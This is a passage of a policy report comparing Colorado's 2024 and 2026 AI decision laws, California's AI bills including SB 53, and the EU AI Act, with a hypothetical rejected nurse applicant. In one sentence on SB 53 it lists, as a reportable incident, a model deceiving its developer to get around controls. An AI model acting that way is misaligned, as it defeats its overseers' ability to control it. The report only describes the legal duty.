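A working group set up by Polis produced a draft framework in March 2026, according to StateScoop. Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman sponsored the resulting bill, which had broad bipartisan support, and Polis signed it on May 14, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported.

The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the reports of discrimination to the attorney general. In 2025, Stauss had expected consumer and labor groups to accept a weaker duty of care and give up those reports and the right to appeal. Instead, they lost the duty of care entirely but kept a form of appeal.

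The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and produces output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet that test, the output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome. The list of covered decisions no longer includes legal services. Zweifel-Keegan told IAPP readers that the law applies to businesses and nonprofits of any size.

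The act also settles the dispute between developers and deployers that had helped defeat the 2025 bill. If someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws over a decision that such a tool influenced, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer in proportion to their responsibility. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. Contracts that shift the cost of one party's discrimination onto the other are void. Holland & Knight (2026) said this change called for immediate review of AI vendor contracts.

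The attorney general is still the only enforcer of the notice and disclosure rules. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that seems fixable, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would need an extra four-tenths of a full-time position.

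### A rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose a nurse applies for a job at a Colorado hospital that ranks applicants with a program it bought from a software company. The program ranks her low and the hospital rejects her. The 2024 act and its replacement both exempt health care providers in some respects, but neither exemption covers hiring.

| Stage | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| When the hospital buys the program | The software company gives it documentation, including on bias testing. | The company gives it documentation on uses, training data and known limitations. |
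| Once the program is in use | The hospital runs a risk program and assesses impact yearly. | The hospital keeps records for three years after each decision. |
| Before the decision | The hospital tells the nurse about the program and its purpose. | The hospital gives notice, which can be a prominent public posting or link. |
| After the rejection | The hospital gives her the main reasons, the program's contribution, and the type and source of data. No deadline. | Within 30 days, the hospital describes the decision and the program's role. It gives details of the program and data on request. |
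| If she objects | She can correct her data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. | She can correct her data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable." |
| If the hospital finds discrimination | It tells the attorney general within 90 days. | The act requires no report. |

The biggest loss for the nurse is the checking that would have happened before she applied. The 2024 law would have required the hospital to look for bias each year, whether or not anyone complained. Under the new law, she has to suspect a problem and act on it herself, and she may have less information to do so. The hospital must explain the program's role in her rejection, but the act does not expressly require it to give the main reasons she was rejected.

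The new law's human review requirement may help her more than the 2024 law's. The 2024 law did not define human review, so a manager could perhaps have glanced at the ranking and confirmed it. The 2026 law requires a trained reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision, considers the primary evidence, such as her résumé, and does not default to the program's output. The weak point is the phrase "commercially reasonable," because a hospital that rejects thousands of applicants might argue that it cannot afford to review them all.

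She cannot sue the hospital for breaking either law's disclosure rules, but neither law stops her from bringing a discrimination claim under existing state law. The 2026 act makes clear that the software company can share liability.

### The attorney general's rules

The new law requires Weiser to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on disclosures after an adverse decision and the rights to correction and human review. He may also clarify "materially influence," a term that determines whether the law covers the hospital. His office published a draft on August 11 and a revised one on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26.

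The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for when an output would fall outside the law. The first required its effect to be trivial, while the second could exclude it if other information played a significantly larger role. The October draft adopted the second, which is better for employers. If the hospital's recruiter read the nurse's full application and relied mainly on that, the hospital might owe her none of the new law's disclosures, even though the recruiter had also seen her ranking.

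The draft still presumes that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. The hospital would have to rebut this, for example by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial other information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this confuses correlation with causation, since a good recruiter and a good program will often agree. Agreement does prove little, but the hospital, unlike the nurse, has the records of how its recruiter decided, so there is a case for making the hospital produce them.

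The draft would also give the nurse more information than the statute explicitly requires. She could obtain her rank or score, and the hospital would have to name the sources of her data, such as a particular data broker or former employer. Crenshaw wanted hospitals and other deployers to disclose only categories of sources. He argued that the statute's phrase "types, categories, and sources of personal data" would not mention categories if companies had to name every source. This argument is weak because "categories" in that phrase describes the data, not its sources. His practical objections are stronger. Tracing data through several vendors is difficult, and applicants might use disclosed scores to work out how a program operates.

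The act also does not specify whether a staffing agency or a hospital must notify a nurse when the agency runs the hiring program and the hospital relies on its results. The Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on which of them should be responsible.

At the October hearing, business groups complained about the short time before the rules take effect, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules are published. Weiser's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and Crenshaw replied that such a statement would not bind future enforcement. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

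Companies may have to comply with the act from January 1 even if the attorney general hasn't finished the rules. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* describes the start date as conditional on the rules being finished, but the act's effective-date clause contains no such condition.

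## California's AI bills and the comparison with the EU AI Act

California has no equivalent of Colorado's 2024 law. Its legislature considered a similar bill, Assembly Bill 2930, but did not pass it, so the state regulates automated decisions mainly through its privacy agency. Legislators have passed laws on frontier models, chatbots and AI-generated media.

### Frontier models: Senate Bills 1047 and 53

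Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to companies that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one. They would have had to check whether the model could help someone attack infrastructure or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and publish statements on their safety testing. The attorney general could have sued after a catastrophe. Andrews covered the bill for the IAPP in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, after the legislature passed it in August 2024.

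By then, amendments had softened the duty from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care," the standard Colorado had just adopted for preventing discrimination. Anthropic, which had suggested some of the changes, cautiously supported the bill. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI safety instead, and Wiener replied that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. Mozilla objected that developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, cannot easily promise the state that nobody will misuse them.

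Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models without considering whether companies used them in high-risk settings. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Wiener based Senate Bill 53 on the report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

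The new law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving weapons assistance, autonomous crime or loss of control could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

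Developers of any size above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The public can also report incidents (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

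Senate Bill 53 requires a company to publish its safety framework, follow it and describe it honestly, but a weak framework can comply because the bill doesn't set a safety standard. Late amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Still, a company that breaks its published promises now risks a penalty, whereas its earlier commitments were voluntary.

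Newsom signed seven AI bills and four privacy bills in 2025, according to David Botero's *California 2025 legislative wrap-up* for the IAPP (2025). Botero describes the frontier law and another on companion chatbots as the first of their kind in the country.

### Automated decisions and the Kemp interview

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 2930 went further than Colorado's law in some respects. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) found that its list of consequential decisions also covered utilities, criminal justice, adoption, reproductive services and voting. A company that found a reasonable risk of discrimination in its impact assessment of a tool could not have used the tool until it reduced that risk. The bill did not pass in the 2024 session.

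The hardest question for drafters was how much a tool must contribute to a decision before the law applies. Businesses told legislators that a low threshold, such as "facilitating" a decision, would catch spreadsheets and scheduling software. Civil rights groups thought a high one, such as "controlling factor," would let companies avoid the law by having a person rubber-stamp the result. Rice and colleagues cited a study of 391 employers under New York City's hiring law, which covers tools that "substantially assist" a decision. Only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. Some of the others may not have used such tools, so the figures don't show how many were evading the law.

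The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, faced the same question when it wrote rules on automated decision-making technology. Its first draft covered tools that "facilitate" human decisions, and a later draft covered those that "substantially facilitate" them. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They took effect in January 2026, but companies already using such tools for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply. Colorado's replacement law takes effect the same day.

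If a for-profit hospital in California uses a program to reject the lowest-ranked job applicants before anyone reads their applications, it must tell applicants about the program beforehand and, on request, explain the program's logic and how it affected the outcome. Applicants can also opt out, unless the hospital lets them appeal to a person with authority to reverse the decision or qualifies for a narrower exception for hiring tools. California's rules on automated decisions don't apply if a recruiter understands the ranking, considers it alongside other information and can overrule it. Colorado's 2026 law could still cover that kind of use if the ranking affected the outcome. Unlike Colorado's law, California's privacy law generally excludes nonprofits, including many hospitals.

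Bracy interviewed Tom Kemp, the agency's executive director, for an episode released on February 6, 2026. The introduction to *California privacy enforcement in 2026* (Bracy, 2026) covers a system that lets residents ask all registered data brokers at once to delete their data, and says more than 215,000 people had signed up. It also mentions that Sabrina Boyson Ross was appointed as the agency's first chief auditor. The show notes (The Privacy Advisor Podcast, 2026) add that the agency was implementing rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, but neither text quotes Kemp on those rules. He discussed automated decisions in a separate conversation with a lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit, described in the firm's *Fireside Chat with CalPrivacy Executive Director Tom Kemp on California Privacy* (2026).

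### The bills signed in 2026

California's legislature took up automated decisions again in 2026, this time only for employment. Senate Bill 947 prohibits employers from using an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone without human review, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). Employees can request the data the system used. Employers also may not use such a system to infer a worker's protected characteristics, such as race or religion.

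Newsom signed several other AI bills from the same session:

- **Senate Bill 1119** requires companion chatbot operators to check users' ages or apply child protections by default, and stops their chatbots from claiming to be human or simulating romantic interest.
- **Assembly Bill 1609** requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let customers ask for a human agent, and to try to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day.
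- **Senate Bill 1000** removes the million-user threshold from California's law on labeling AI-generated content. Connecticut's new law keeps a similar threshold.
- **Senate Bills 1111 and 1050** address unauthorized digital replicas of real people and the use of AI-generated performers in advertisements.

In September, Newsom also signed two bills setting standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Senate Bill 53 had lost its audit requirement a year earlier.

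### How the EU AI Act works

The EU put most of these subjects into one law, the AI Act, which sorts AI uses by risk. Kaminski (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describes the Act's core as an extension of Europe's product safety system, in which a manufacturer must show that a product meets legal requirements before selling it.

The EU AI Act bans some uses, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (with medical and safety exceptions), and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Two more bans, on AI systems that create nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on December 2, 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that they came from an amendment adopted in July 2026.

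High-risk systems are legal but regulated. Some are safety components of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and elevators. Others are used for purposes the Act lists, including hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and border control. If the hospital were in the EU, that list would cover its ranking program. The software company, which the Act calls the provider, would have to meet requirements that Pillsbury summarizes as risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It would then carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the program meets the requirements, before attaching the CE mark and registering the program in an EU database.

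For hiring software, the company does this check itself, with no outside inspector, so the check is less independent than a phrase like "product approval" suggests. The company does take a legal risk if it signs a false declaration. The hospital would have to assign a trained person to oversee the program, tell applicants that it was using the program, and explain the program's role in a rejection if the applicant asked. A public hospital would also have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights.

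Separate transparency duties cover chatbots and deepfakes, whether or not they are high-risk. These duties have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most other AI uses carry few or no new duties.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Open-source models are largely exempt unless they pose "systemic risk" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The Act presumes such a risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and requires their providers to test them, reduce risks and report incidents.

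Wiener's office argued that Senate Bill 53 provides more accountability because companies must publish their safety plans, while the EU has them disclose theirs privately to a regulator. The contrast is fair for the plans themselves, but companies can redact what they publish in California. They also give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for banned uses, and €15 million or 3% for most other violations. Under Colorado's 2024 law, the maximum was $20,000 per violation, according to WashU Law.

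### Bracy's EU reporting

Bracy covered the EU AI Act while the European Parliament was still negotiating it. For *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations* (2022), he interviewed Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act. Tudorache expected it to leave 80% to 90% of AI activities unregulated and called this "the only reasonable entry point."

The article gives more space to disagreement than any published introduction to Bracy's state AI interviews. Kai Zenner, an aide to the German MEP Axel Voss, wanted a narrow definition of AI to avoid overlap with other laws. Caterina Rodelli of the digital rights group Access Now thought a narrow definition would leave out harmful systems. She also argued that organizations using AI should assess its effects, because it would be unfair to leave all the compliance work to providers. Businesses in Colorado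 later disagreed over the same division of responsibility.

Zenner also criticized human oversight, which state legislators usually treat as a safeguard. If an AI system guided eye surgery more precisely than a doctor could, he argued, making a doctor intervene might injure the patient. This is a good objection to requiring intervention in every high-risk use. It is weaker in hiring, where a second look at a rejected application takes time but doesn't endanger anyone.

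Alberto Di Felice of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE warned that companies would have to comply with the EU AI Act before the technical standards for doing so were ready. He predicted "zero harmonized standards" within two years of the law's passage. He was largely right, and the European Commission cited the late standards when it proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties.

The article is also the best record of what Tudorache told Bracy, since it quotes their conversation at length. The podcast version appeared on December 1, 2022. Its introduction, IAPP's *The EU AI Act* (2022), lists its topics as the risk framework, the overlap with EU privacy law and the remaining disputes.

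Bracy's next guest on the subject was Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at Euractiv, after negotiators reached a political agreement on the EU AI Act on December 8, 2023. The IAPP introduction credits Bertuzzi with providing insight into the closed-door talks but does not include his opinions. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe Advances its AI Act*, an interview with Justin Hendrix, Bertuzzi said the talks had nearly failed over how to regulate the models behind systems like ChatGPT. Negotiators agreed on rules for all such models and additional rules for the most powerful.

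Laura Caroli, who negotiated for Tudorache's counterpart Brando Benifei, appeared twice. According to the IAPP introduction, the May 2024 episode covers her account of the negotiations, her answers to critics and how the Act differs from EU privacy law. She returned in December 2025 to discuss the proposed amendments, including the high-risk delay, in Bracy's *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus*.

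### Did Colorado follow the EU?

Bracy is not known to have published a direct comparison of the EU Act with the Colorado or Connecticut measures. The closest is his January 2026 episode with Omer Tene, but the episode notes list the two subjects separately, so the comparison below relies on the laws and bills themselves. The Connecticut column describes the version of Senate Bill 2 that passed the state Senate in 2024.

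| | EU AI Act | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 | Connecticut SB 2 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights | Prevent algorithmic discrimination | Give people notice and recourse | Prevent algorithmic discrimination | Make catastrophic risks more transparent |
| Trigger | Type of use, product or model | Substantial factor in a consequential decision | Material influence on a consequential decision | Substantial factor in a consequential decision | Training above 10²⁶ operations |
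| Who is bound | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million revenue |
| Bans | Yes | None | None | None for decision tools | None |
| Assessments | Provider's check before sale; rights assessment by some deployers | Yearly impact assessment by deployer | None | Impact assessment by deployer | Catastrophic-risk assessments by large developers |
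| Individual rights | Notice, explanation and complaint | Notice, reasons, correction and appeal | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | Notice, reasons, correction and appeal | Whistleblower protection for some staff |
| Enforcer | National authorities; Commission for general-purpose models | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | Stages from February 2025; high-risk duties from December 2027 | June 30, 2026, but unenforced; repealed January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Never enacted | January 1, 2026 |

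The claim that Colorado copied Europe appeared as soon as Polis signed the 2024 law. In its client alert *From Brussels to Boulder*, the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that the state had adopted classifications similar to the EU's. Both laws put their heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, distinguish those who build AI from those who use it, and cover hiring, education and credit. Both can also apply to companies based elsewhere, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Colorado and EU AI Laws Raise Several Risks for Tech Businesses* (2024).

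The best evidence of borrowing is in the exemptions. The EU Act exempts some listed systems that do only "a narrow procedural task," and some that look for "deviations from prior decision-making patterns." Colorado's 2024 law used both phrases. Two legislatures are unlikely to have written the second phrase independently, and the EU text had been public for months when Colorado passed its bill.

Much of the borrowing was indirect, though. Colorado modeled its law on Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, which introduced the "substantial factor" test. Rice and colleagues traced the idea of a decision with "legal or similarly significant effects" to the EU's older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Similar wording was already common in US state privacy laws. The definition of AI that most states use comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members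 include the United States.

Colorado's law also left out the most distinctive parts of the EU system. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* noted that it banned no AI uses. It also had no conformity assessment, CE mark or separate rules for general-purpose models. A developer could sell a hiring program without first certifying that it met a product standard. The law's duty of reasonable care was closer to American negligence law than to product regulation.

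The claim is right about the 2024 law's scope and some of its wording, but wrong about how the law worked. Senator Ted Cruz's description of the state bills as mirroring "strict EU-style" regulation overstated the resemblance. The description fits Colorado's 2026 law even less well, because that law drops the high-risk category and the duty of care, although it keeps an exemption for "narrow procedural tasks."

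Some people in Bracy's and his colleagues' reporting doubted that others would copy the EU closely. In 2022, Tudorache told Bracy that Europe and the United States would "likely have different norms" but could share principles and standards. He later said in IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* that the "Brussels effect," in which EU rules shape law and business elsewhere, "will not suffice" for AI. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's AI institute told Andrews in 2024 that a Brussels or Sacramento effect was less likely for AI than for privacy.

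### Postponement in the EU, replacement in Colorado

The EU and Colorado both dropped their original timetables for high-risk AI in 2026. The EU duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The July amendment moved the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028. Leaseurope (2026) reported the new dates before the amendment's publication.

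Colorado and the EU both faced complaints about cost and readiness, but there is no known evidence that either one's retreat caused the other's. Colorado had already delayed its law once when the European Commission proposed its amendment on November 19, 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Colorado replaced its law two months before the EU adopted that amendment.

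The EU kept the main duties for high-risk systems but gave companies more time to meet them, so the hospital's software supplier would still have to complete a conformity assessment. Colorado's replacement law requires no comparable check.
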